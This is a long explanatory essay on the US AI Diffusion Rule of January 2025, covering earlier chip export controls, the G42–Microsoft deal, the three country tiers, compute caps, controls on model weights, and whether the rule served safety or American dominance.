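# The US AI Diffusion Rule of 2025: Country Tiers for AI Chips, and Whether They Served Safety or American Dominance

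## US controls on AI chips before 2025, and three reasons given for them

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US export regulation on the chips that train and run advanced AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls within the Commerce Department, published it on 15 January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. Its formal title was *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule sorted countries into three groups. The US and 18 allies and partners kept nearly free access to American chips, a large middle group had limited access, and a group of adversaries had almost none. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and removed most of it from the regulations in November 2026.

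People defend controls of this kind on three grounds, and often run them together. The frontier-risk rationale is that chips and model weights need guarding because advanced AI could cause grave harm in anyone's careless or malicious hands. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models at a given time and the computing clusters needed to train them. The denial rationale is that chips must not reach China and other adversaries, because of what their armies and intelligence services would do with them. The lead rationale is that the US should stay ahead of all other countries in AI, including its friends, and that those countries should build on American technology. People disagree about how much each rationale counted in the 2025 rule, and much of that disagreement goes back to the earlier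 controls.

### Why chips, and why Washington can control them

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of weights through an enormous number of arithmetic steps. No single processor can do that in a useful time, so developers link thousands of them in a data centre to work in parallel. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), lists large clusters of advanced chips among the elements critical for training. Biden's National Security Adviser, Jake Sullivan (2024), made the same point to an audience of officers in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*. Talent and algorithms matter too, but chips are easier to control than knowledge or files because they are physical goods that officials can count.

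BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs per second times the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (990 × 16). Computing power is often measured in H100-equivalents.

Very few firms can supply such chips. *The AI Export Dilemma*, a December 2024 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, noted that American firms design and own the largest share of the world's high-end AI chips, and that China could not yet make enough for itself, let alone for export. Foreign factories, above all TSMC's in Taiwan, make most of the chips, but they rely on American software and machinery. Gibson Dunn describes four "chokepoints" at which the US and its allies held a large advantage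 in 2022: the chips, the machines that make them, the parts of those machines, and the software for both.

The US exercises that advantage through the foreign direct product rule, under which BIS claims authority over an item made abroad if certain American technology, software or equipment went into producing it. A chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese customer can therefore need US government permission even if it never enters the United States. Nearly all advanced chips depend on some American input, so the rule covers most of the world's supply. The US had already used it to cut Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, off from American technology, according to a law-firm note on JD Supra. However, Gibson Dunn's lawyers thought that BIS's use of such rules had arguably far exceeded its ability to enforce them abroad.

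An export licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. A licence exception is a standing permission in the regulations that lets exporters who meet its conditions ship without applying. When an exporter does have to apply, the regulations often set a presumption for the decision. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant shows good reason to approve, so a licence requirement can close a market. Under a presumption of approval, they agree unless they find a problem, so the same requirement may only let the government monitor sales.

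### From China to the Gulf

BIS began by notifying individual companies. In late August 2022, it told Nvidia and AMD that certain chips now needed a licence for China, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini in *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls*. On 16 September, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) rejected the long-standing "sliding scale" approach to export policy, under which the US aimed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

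Sullivan was talking about competitors, and elsewhere in the speech he discussed closer technological ties with allies, so seeking the largest possible lead over China need not mean seeking one over France. The change still matters, because a country can stop once it is two generations ahead, but a lead "as large as possible" has no stopping point. Sullivan justified the new goal by how foundational the technologies are, without citing a particular weapon.

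The first general controls followed on 7 October, and the law firm Covington, in *U.S. Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022), saw them as the approach Sullivan had previewed. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China, and told its officials to presume denial in most cases. It also restricted chipmaking equipment and wrote new foreign direct product rules to cover chips made abroad. The reasons BIS gave were almost all about China: faster military decisions, electronic warfare, the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and surveillance of Chinese citizens. BIS was relying almost purely on the denial rationale, presenting AI as something that strengthens a rival's military and hardly at all as a hazard in its own right.

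A year later, BIS revised the controls in a second rule titled *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), because some chips outside the 2022 definition had proved nearly as good for training as those it covered. The new rule covered any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, about three-tenths that of an H100. It also added a test of performance density (TPP relative to chip area) so that buyers could not get round the limit by using a larger number of smaller chips.

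BIS also cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. It began requiring a licence for sales anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, including China. It also extended the licence requirement from China to dozens of other countries on its lists of national-security, missile-proliferation and arms-embargo concerns, except close partners. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Sam Winter-Levy, 2025) notes that these included the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which both wanted a lot of computing power and had close ties to Beijing. For the newly covered countries without an arms embargo, BIS presumed approval unless the buyer's parent company was Chinese or similarly barred. BIS said in its press release,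 *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), that it wanted to see more clearly where the chips went.

Unlike the 2022 preamble, the 2023 text also refers to "frontier" AI and to large dual-use models that could help in designing weapons of mass destruction. This sounds like the frontier-risk rationale, but the user BIS had in mind was still the Chinese military. BIS also quoted the premise of its governing statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, that national security requires the US to keep its leadership in science, technology and manufacturing. So the language of all three rationales was present by October 2023, though BIS relied mainly on denial.

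### What G42 gave up

The new licence requirement got its main test in Abu Dhabi, where the AI company G42 wanted Nvidia chips but ran its data centres partly on Huawei servers. The UAE's national security adviser oversees G42, according to the Associated Press in *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told Fortune (2023) that the company would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware. G42 was under some pressure to do so. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg Law, for *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024), that it had reached an understanding with BIS to pare back its presence in China or face potentially punitive measures.

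The public part came in April 2024, when Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat, and that G42 would move its data platform and other essential infrastructure to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. By then, according to Reuters (*Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in Emirati AI firm G42*), G42 had sold its Chinese investments and started removing Chinese equipment. The two companies also signed a binding "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that the agreement commits both companies to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, technology transfer, data protection, responsible AI and customer identity checks.

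In return, chips went to the UAE, but through an American company. Under licences the Commerce Department approved in 2024, Microsoft built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there. The A100 is an older chip of about 5,000 TPP, so this equals about 6,800 H100s.

Only some of the deal's conditions addressed leaks to China. Removing Huawei servers plausibly closes a channel for espionage, while moving the company's platform to Azure makes it a long-term customer of an American cloud. The White House seems to have particularly valued excluding a rival supplier, judging by the headline of *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024), which goes on to say that the deal got Huawei out of the way. Some in Congress doubted that the deal was safe at all. The House Select Committee on China warned that "the devil is in the details" and wanted a formal intelligence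 assessment of the risks.

The bargaining was also slow. BIS had formally presumed approval for the UAE, but Winter-Levy describes months of negotiation that frustrated most of the parties. The Carnegie Endowment reported that Microsoft complained repeatedly about the wait, even after G42 had reportedly done what Washington asked. Emirati sources told Carnegie that the Chinese government was citing the delays as proof that the Americans were arrogant and unreliable. These negotiations covered only one company in one country, while governments across the Gulf and southeast Asia were planning data centres of their own.

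### A programme for trusted data centres

In autumn 2024, BIS tried a more general approach, based on its existing scheme for validated end users (VEUs). Under that scheme, it approved companies in India and China in advance to receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), in force from 2 October, added a version for data centres in countries to which AI chip exports required a licence, except countries under an arms embargo.

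BIS asked applicants for a list of current and potential customers, plans for physical and computer security, the computing power each use required, and any business ties to sanctioned organisations. The operator had to agree to on-site reviews by US officials, and its government had to give Washington assurances about safe and secure use. Once approved, the operator had to report twice a year on its chips, their uses and the customers they served. BIS could also forbid it to supply computing power above set thresholds to countries of concern. That condition filled a gap, since a shipment licence alone does not stop a Chinese customer from renting the same chips over the internet.

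BIS gave its clearest early statement of the frontier-risk rationale in the preamble. It wrote that advanced models could "diffuse dangerous capabilities" by making it easier to develop cyberweapons or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This concern applies to anyone who might use AI to develop such weapons, but BIS raised it in a passage about adversaries' capabilities, just before discussing Chinese surveillance. In the same preamble, BIS praised AI for tutoring students and monitoring patients in poorer regions. The press release, *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), presents the programme as part of a strategy to ensure that the US "leads the way" in responsible AI.

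Under the VEU programme, approved companies did not need a licence for each shipment, but BIS still had to vet each company individually and consult its host government. The programme also did not settle how much computing power a country like the UAE should have in total. Winter-Levy traces the 2025 rule to these problems. Officials found deal-by-deal licensing too cumbersome to scale, and wanted a standard system of bulk approval in which American cloud companies, and some trusted local ones, would act as gatekeepers. They also wanted to keep American firms from moving too much of America's computing power to states that were neither democracies nor allies, which faster licensing would not have prevented.

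### Spreading American AI or holding it back

Officials had been quietly debating which approach to take. The Carnegie Endowment drew on dozens of interviews with companies, policymakers and foreign officials, and found three camps, which it called control, diffusion and leverage.

Supporters of control wanted to keep the most advanced chips and weights within a small group of allies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose June 2024 memo was widely read in Washington, expected breakthroughs within a few years that could decide the balance of power. On that view, a data centre in the Gulf is a strategic asset that the host could spy on or even seize. Supporters also argued on safety grounds that exporting large clusters would let more countries join the race to the frontier, and that each new racer would leave the others less room for testing and caution. This argument is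 important to the history of the rule because it uses the dangers of AI to justify an American lead, but it also assumes that the leaders would use their lead to be careful. Carnegie observed that the race between the US and China was already giving both sides reasons to cut corners.

Supporters of diffusion wanted to sell quickly because customers who build on one country's cloud find it costly to switch, so the first seller tends to keep them. Refusing to sell, they argued, may only help a competitor. They pointed to US controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped rival space industries grow. Many also expected AI to spread slowly, more like electricity than the atomic bomb. If so, wide use matters more than a year's lead at the frontier. American chipmakers and software companies had obvious commercial reasons to agree, but their motives don't affect whether the argument is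 right. That depends mostly on how soon AI becomes transformative and how soon China can export good chips, and in 2024 nobody could be confident about either.

Leverage meant selling chips on conditions, as with G42, and Carnegie judged that the Biden administration was leaning towards this approach. There was less agreement on what the conditions should be. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI wanted to use access to chips to spread safety and security rules. Others would have asked for almost anything, from votes at the United Nations to military bases. Officials were also considering a cap on computing power for each country, which one industry source called a "trustometer", a public measure of how far Washington trusted each government.

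### What each reason would lead one to expect

If frontier risk were the only concern, a chip control would depend on the size and security of the cluster, regardless of country, and would also cover careless American companies. Heim and O'Keefe's proposals come close to this: recipients would report AI incidents and protect model weights from theft, while small amounts of computing power would remain unrestricted. A control meant to deny chips to an adversary instead targets that adversary wherever it operates. The 2023 headquarters test, for example, covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country but not neighbouring companies.

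The rationale of preserving America's lead is harder to pin down because its two aims conflict. Staying ahead of every other country is a reason to withhold chips, even from friendly countries with secure data centres. But the rationale also includes getting other countries to build on American technology, which favours selling them chips, preferably on terms that tie them to American suppliers, as with G42's move to Microsoft's cloud.

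Most measures serve more than one of these purposes. Under the 2024 programme, the security plan that BIS required of a data centre makes it harder to steal a dangerous model, and the limits on customers keep computing power from China. The programme also gives the operator American chips, subject to American inspection, on terms that Washington can withdraw. An official could have approved the same text for any one of these reasons alone.

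Critics of such arrangements use the word "hegemony" rather than "lead". Hegemony is dominance by one state that sets the terms on which others may use a technology, and it lasts partly because the others accept that state's reasons. A country can be ahead without hegemony if it sells its products and lets buyers use them as they like. In the G42 agreement, the US did set terms, including whose servers an Emirati company could run. It is less clear whether the Emiratis accepted the American reasons or merely complied, though the threat of punitive measures suggests that pressure had a good deal to do with it.

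## What the January 2025 rule required of each group of countries

The G42 negotiations took months and settled the terms for one company. The January 2025 rule replaced that kind of bargaining with published terms. BIS required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions. How much a buyer could get, and how easily, depended mainly on where the chips would be located and where the buyer's parent company had its headquarters. A shorter set of provisions placed similar controls on the weights of the most advanced models.

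### A licence for the whole world

Before the rule, an exporter could send H100s to Britain, Poland or Malaysia without a licence, unless the buyer had a parent company in China or another embargoed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement to every country. It kept the 2023 threshold, a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with a performance density of at least 5.92. BIS widened the foreign direct product rule to match, so a chip that TSMC made in Taiwan for a French customer also needed American permission. Less powerful chips stayed under the 2023 controls, which apply only to listed countries.

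Two exceptions applied everywhere outside tier three. One exempted chips that met the threshold but were not designed or marketed for data centres. The other let private companies receive chips to develop, make or store them, so that chips sent to a factory or warehouse in Malaysia would not count against Malaysia's allowance. The company had to keep count of the chips it received and sent out, and it could not train models on them while it held them.

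### Tier one: 18 partners

Ten of the 18 partners were among the EU's 27 members: France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS gave two criteria for inclusion. The government had to have measures against diversion, in which controlled chips, or remote use of them, reach a country or company that is not allowed to have them. The country also needed an "ecosystem" in which firms would use AI to advance the common security and foreign-policy interests of the US and its allies.

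Companies from these countries could buy unlimited chips without a licence for use in any tier-one country. They had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips on to companies from outside tier one, and not to rent them to such companies for training a model large enough to fall under the new controls on weights. Once a buyer's chips added up to 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, the exporter had to file the certificate with BIS.

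The rule considered both where a data centre was located and where the company's ultimate parent had its headquarters. A data-centre firm in Frankfurt owned by an Indian group could not use the tier-one exception and had to apply for a licence, while a German-owned firm in the same city could order chips without one. If the owner was Chinese, officials would presume denial wherever the data centre was.

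The rule was less clear when a company had its headquarters in one tier and built in another. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the review policy, in which one paragraph gives an American company building in a tier-two country on an ordinary licence a presumption of approval because of its headquarters. The next paragraph applies the host country's cap because of the location. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) leaned towards the cap in its published answers to questions, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which said that chips licensed to a company without validated status would count against the host country's allowance.

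### Tier three, and the case of Cyprus

Tier three consisted of Macau and the countries in BIS's Country Group D:5, its list of places under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Myanmar and Venezuela. BIS kept its strict policy for this tier, under which it presumed it would deny a license for any advanced AI chip going there or to a company with its ultimate parent there. The new exceptions for small orders and manufacturing did not apply, and no company from tier three could become a validated end user.

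Cyprus is hard to place in a tier because it is an EU member on the US arms-embargo list, and BIS did not mention it in the preamble. In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), Wójtowicz and Zaręba of the Polish Institute of International Affairs put every EU member that joined in 2004 or later in tier two, which would include Cyprus. That reading makes some sense, since Washington suspended the embargo in October 2022 and has kept renewing the suspension, most recently for the year from October 2025, according to *US suspends arms embargo on Cyprus for one year* (2025) in the trade journal WorldECR.

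BIS defined tier three by membership of Group D:5 and made no allowance for countries whose embargo was suspended. For less powerful chips, it made an exception for D:5 countries that also appear on its lists of partners (groups A:5 and A:6), but it made no such exception for advanced chips. Read literally, the rule put Cyprus in tier three for as long as BIS kept it in Group D:5, and an application to export advanced chips to a data centre in Nicosia would have faced a presumption of denial. BIS may not have intended this, but it never enforced the rule, so the question stayed theoretical.

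### Tier two: small orders and the country cap

All other countries were in tier two, which put Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and the UAE in the same group as Yemen. BIS expressed each allowance as the combined total processing performance (TPP) of the chips involved. Dividing an allowance by 15,830, the H100's TPP, converts it to H100-equivalents.

Under the smallest allowance, each buyer could import 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence if the exporter shipped directly to the buyer and notified BIS. The limit applied to the buyer's ultimate parent, so a group could not multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that these purchases did not count towards the country cap. BIS also set no separate national limit on them. Thirty unrelated buyers could therefore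 import about 51,000 H100s in one year, slightly more than the country cap allowed over three years, though the chips would be divided among them.

The rule loosened controls for some countries. CSIS notes that buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a licence for every advanced chip since 2023. They could now buy small quantities without one. But the rule introduced limits for buyers in countries such as Poland and Malaysia, who had faced none before.

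Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards a cap for each country. BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed to a country reached 790 million TPP, about 49,900 H100s, and would refuse applications after that. The cap was a single total for 2025 to 2027, so a country that used it up in 2025 would get no more chips by this route until 2028. Broken or resold chips no longer counted. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, and a licence generally lasted one year instead of the usual four. The review policy had no formula for sharing the cap among a country's buyers, which favoured whoever applied first. It also didn't adjust the cap for population, so India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same cap as Luxembourg, with about 700,000.

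CSIS prices 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, and notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on about 25,000 A100s. At about 5,000 TPP each, those A100s total 125 million TPP, so the cap would allow six such clusters. If one owner held all 49,900 H100s and ran them at two-fifths of their peak speed, a realistic rate for a big training run, they would perform 10^26 operations, the threshold at which BIS began to control a model's weights, in about two months. The cap alone would therefore not have stopped a tier-two country from training one model of that size, but it would have stopped the country from keeping up as the largest clusters grew.

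A government could raise its country's cap to up to double, or 1.58 billion TPP (about 99,800 H100s), if it assured Washington that it would protect the chips in line with US national-security interests. The Departments of State and Commerce would lead the talks, and BIS would then add the country to a published list. A company that wanted more chips than the cap allowed could request talks in its licence application, and had to name officials in its own government whom the Americans could contact. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), an online copy of that part of the regulations, shows that the list was still blank at the end of July 2025.

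### Validated companies

The rule gave the biggest allowances to validated end users (VEUs). BIS split its 2024 programme for data centres into two kinds of approval, national and universal.

National status was open to companies from any country outside tier three, but each approval covered only one company in one country. Its ceiling on total installed computing power rose every quarter at first, from 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025 to about 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of that year, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. Chips installed under national status did not count toward the country cap, and several companies in the same country could hold the status, each with its own ceiling. BIS said it set the ceilings about twelve months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

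Universal status was for companies from the US and the 18 partners. With one approval, such a company could build data centres anywhere outside tier three, within limits on how it spread its computing power:

- A US company had to keep at least 50 per cent in the United States.
- No company could place more than 25 per cent outside tier one (counting the US as part of it).
- No company could place more than 7 per cent in any one tier-two country.

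The percentages applied to all the advanced chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. They were close to the industry's existing distribution of capacity. CSIS cites data from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that over half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was in the US and more than three-quarters was in tier one. A company planning to put many of its chips in one tier-two country could still reach the 7 per cent limit.

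BIS also committed to deciding complete universal applications within 30 days, "as appropriate", and to adding no conditions beyond those in its published guidelines. It set no deadline for national applicants and reserved the right to ask them for more depending on the location.

### One American company beside a whole country

Suppose an American cloud company has universal status and owns chips equivalent to one million H100s. It would face the following limits, shown with a tier-two country's own allowances for comparison.

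| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| The company's minimum in the United States | 500,000 |
| The company's maximum across all tier-two countries | 250,000 |
| The company's maximum in one tier-two country | 70,000 |
| A tier-two country's cap on ordinary licences, 2025 to 2027 | 49,900 |
| The same cap, doubled by a government agreement | 99,800 |
| One nationally validated company in that country, end of 2025 | 100,000 |
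| The same company in 2027 | 320,000 |

In one country, the American company could install 70,000 H100-equivalents, 40 per cent more computing power than all of that country's unvalidated buyers could license over three years. To use its full allowance of 250,000, it would have to spread the chips over at least four tier-two countries, since three could take only 210,000. None of these chips would count against the hosts' caps. If three American companies of this size each built up to the limit in the same country, that country would have 210,000 American-owned H100-equivalents on its territory in addition to its own allowance.

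Once a local company obtained national status, it could have more chips in its own country by the end of 2025 than the American company could put there. But the American company's allowance had no fixed ceiling, because it was 7 per cent of the company's total fleet and rose as the fleet grew. To match the local company's 320,000 H100-equivalents in 2027, the American company would need about 4.6 million in all. The comparison therefore depended largely on whether BIS would grant national status to foreign companies, and how quickly.

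### Why a fixed cap bought fewer chips each year

A cap set in TPP allows fewer chips as chips become more powerful. CSIS converted the allowances into quantities of two newer Nvidia products, the B200 and the GB300. Its figures imply a TPP of about 36,000 for a B200, compared with 15,830 for an H100, so 50,000 H100s are equivalent to about 22,000 B200s (50,000 × 15,830 ÷ 36,000). For 2027, CSIS extrapolated from the research group Epoch AI's estimate that AI hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years.

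| Allowance | H100 | B200 | GB300 | Typical 2027 chip (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country cap, rounded up | 50,000 | 21,988 | 13,193 | 6,373 |
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 1,700 | 742 | 449 | 217 |
| National VEU ceiling for 2027 | 319,874 | 140,666 | 84,400 | 40,773 |

CSIS concludes that caps which look generous soon become restrictive. That is right, because a country with a fixed cap would fall behind others whose clusters kept growing. The falling chip counts don't quite explain the restriction. By BIS's measure, 13,193 GB300s do as much arithmetic as 50,000 H100s, so a country that filled its cap with the newer chips would lose no computing power.

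The national VEU ceiling followed the size of cluster that BIS expected to be one generation behind the frontier. In the first quarter of 2025, one such cluster was 633 million TPP, and the country cap was a quarter larger, at 790 million. By 2027, the ceiling would have risen to 5.06 billion TPP, more than six times the total a country could license under its cap.

### The control on model weights

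For the first time, BIS also required a licence to send model weights abroad. The control covered closed models, whose weights are unpublished, if they were trained with 10^26 or more operations. The exception for tier-one companies also applied to these weights, so those companies could hold them in any country outside tier three if the data centre met the rule's main security requirements. BIS would presume denial for recipients with a parent company outside tier one.

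Another foreign direct product rule extended the control to foreign models. If a French developer trained a closed model of this size in France on Nvidia chips, it would need American permission to send the weights to an Indian company, and would probably not get it. The rule did not stop the developer from letting the Indian company use the model over the internet, because BIS placed no new restrictions on access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to a model and receive answers.

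Published weights were exempt, whatever the size of the model. Anyone could also train a published model further, and the result stayed outside the control if the additional training used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. The French developer could have avoided the control by publishing its weights, and CSIS expected the exemption to push tier-two countries towards open models.

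The threshold could also rise, because the control did not apply to a closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt. Developers could classify their own models or ask BIS to do so, and the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy could give technical opinions. In January 2025 BIS knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the threshold started at that figure.

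BIS described this provision in two ways that sometimes conflict. In the preamble, it said it would exempt closed models that are less powerful than the best published model. In the regulation itself, it compared the number of operations used in training. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a closed model, and someone else publishes a better one that took only 5 × 10^25. The closed model would need no licence under the preamble's test, but it would need one under the regulation because its training took more operations.

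BIS also wanted cloud companies to watch for controlled model weights leaving the US. If an American provider trained a controlled model for a customer with a parent outside tier one, even if the work was for the customer's US subsidiary, BIS told the provider to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. A provider that ignored the warning risked aiding a violation.

### Security and human-rights conditions

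To become a VEU of either kind, a company had to accept a long list of conditions, many of them broader versions of terms that G42 alone had agreed to. The company had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from tier-three suppliers such as Huawei, and that it had no ties to military or intelligence bodies on BIS's restricted lists. It also had to report to BIS twice a year, accounting for its chips facility by facility.

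Data centres had to meet strict physical and computer security requirements, including FedRAMP High, the US government's most demanding security standard for cloud services. An outside assessor had to confirm every year that they met this standard. BIS banned windows in the core server areas and required either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion-detection system with a response within 15 minutes. The operator needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, army or intelligence services of a tier-three country.

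The operator had to keep controlled weights on machines that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave those machines through each connection. If a connection's permitted rate would let a thief copy out a full set of weights within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a tightly defined API.

Applicants for national status had to list their customers, as under the 2024 programme, and explain how they would check that the chips were still in the right country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal takes to travel between the chip and a trusted server nearby. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves that the chip is close. The text that AGORA reproduces is unclear about whether the applicant's government needed an agreement with Washington. In one passage, BIS may seek assurances from that government before approving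 the company, but in another, an arrangement between the two governments is a condition of eligibility.

Validated companies also needed BIS's permission to train a model above the weights threshold outside tier one, or to rent out chips for such training to a company from outside tier one. They could fine-tune an existing model if this took no more than a quarter of its original training operations. They could also let customers run finished models, and BIS would prohibit this only if equivalent restrictions applied to computing power in the US. A company with national status could therefore own 320,000 H100-equivalents in 2027 but would still need BIS's permission to train a frontier model on them in its home country.

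Under the broad human-rights conditions, an applicant needed a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to do so. Once approved, it had to ensure that nobody used the chips to abuse human rights or repress democracy, including through censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive collection of genetic data. BIS could revoke a company's status, in one country or worldwide, if the company broke any of the conditions.

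Companies took on these duties when they obtained validated status. A German company buying chips for use in Germany did not have them, and neither did a small buyer in Kenya using the licence-free allowance, though older bans on certain users and uses still applied to both. The rule also did not require an American developer to guard its model weights if it stored them in the US and never sought universal status, because storing weights in the US is not an export.

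### When it was to apply

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, when BIS started counting chips against the country caps, and was published in the Federal Register two days later. Companies could use some of the new exceptions immediately but did not have to comply with the restrictions until 15 May 2025, which was also the deadline for public comments. Shipments already on their way on 15 May had until 16 June to arrive. BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to meet the requirements on data-centre security, cybersecurity and staff vetting.

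The May deadline never took practical effect because BIS announced shortly before it that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. But the government's online code still contained the tier-one exception on 7 August 2026, including its one-time certificate and its test of where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered, as eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows.

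## The reasons the rule gave, compared with what it did

BIS justified the rule in a long preamble, and the White House did so in a fact sheet on the day of release, 13 January 2025. The two documents list much the same dangers, but they differ on how the controls related to American leadership in AI. Several of the rule's provisions are easier to explain by the reasons in the fact sheet than by those in the preamble.

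### The case in the preamble

The first reason the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave for the rule was the risk of misuse. Citing the Director of National Intelligence's February 2024 threat assessment, BIS wrote that AI models could support military and intelligence work, help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, strengthen offensive cyber operations and assist mass surveillance. Its main example was a model trained on chemical or biological data that gives amateurs the protocols and troubleshooting advice to produce a weapon cheaply. BIS also cited an April 2024 Department of Homeland Security report for the point that terrorists and other non-state attackers would benefit as well as governments.

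BIS's earlier controls covered countries whose armed forces could benefit from even a few advanced chips. With the new rule, BIS also wanted to limit how many chips went to other countries, because a large cluster can train a frontier model. A thief can copy the resulting weights, send them anywhere instantly, and remove the safeguards that the developer built into its chatbot. BIS gave the example of a terrorist group that obtains the weights once and keeps the model's full abilities permanently. It therefore controlled both the large clusters and the weights.

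The frontier-risk rationale covers careless actors as well as malicious ones, but BIS said little about carelessness. It quoted one sentence from Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, which warned that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lack protections. It did not develop the point or discuss a developer losing control of its own model, a standard worry among AI safety researchers by then.

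In the preamble, BIS gave misuse as the reason for having controls. It also appealed again to the Export Control Reform Act's premise about American leadership, but mostly as a reason to keep the controls narrow. It reasoned that American developers might need large clusters abroad, and might need to store models there to serve foreign customers well, so the controls had to leave room for both. It also cited leadership as a reason to give industry four months before the restrictions applied.

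Finally, BIS expected "staged" diffusion to give officials and developers time to learn more about the risks of each generation of models, and to develop safety measures, before the largest clusters and the most advanced weights spread around the world. This is the clearest form of the frontier-risk rationale, and BIS gave it one sentence in a list of benefits.

### What officials said the rule was for

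In its fact sheet, the White House put leadership first. It said the United States had to ensure that the world's use of AI rested on American technology and that adversaries could not easily abuse advanced systems. In the White House's view, it was essential that the country not "offshore" the technology and that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Universal validated status would let trusted companies expand abroad "while keeping frontier training at home". Governments could double their country's cap by aligning their policies on export controls, technology security and clean energy with Washington's, though clean energy has no obvious connection to bioweapons or Chinese chip smuggling.

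The two phrases imply different policies. Putting AI on American rails means having as many foreign data centres as possible use American chips, but keeping training at home means limiting the largest ones. The administration reconciled the two by letting other countries run AI on American equipment while the US and its close partners produced the most advanced models. Jake Sullivan described the rule in almost these terms in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), and his "home" included closely allied countries.

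The day before the release, Sullivan told reporters that the US was only six to 18 months ahead of China in AI and that the government had a duty to preserve and extend the lead, particularly over strategic competitors, according to Fox Business' *Biden White House announces 'final rule' on AI chip exports*. He did not want training capacity "off-shored" as chips and batteries had been. The battery comparison is about industry, since a foreign battery factory does not help anyone build a weapon of mass destruction. Still, many people in Washington regard dependence on foreign factories as a security problem in itself, and Sullivan's main concern was plainly China. He said on 13 January that the stakes would be "profound" if China determined the future of AI and the US did not, as PBS News' *White House holds news briefing as officials say Israel-Hamas ceasefire deal near* reported.

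Commerce officials focused more on denying the technology to adversaries. In the department's press release, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of keeping the most advanced AI away from foreign adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners. Matthew Borman, the acting head of export administration, mentioned weapons systems and other military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the rule to both AI safety and export-control audiences. Its web page about the rule listed two earlier speeches among its public statements. Raimondo gave one to the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members study and test AI models. Thea Kendler, then the assistant secretary for export administration, gave the other at the WorldECR Forum, a conference for export-control specialists.

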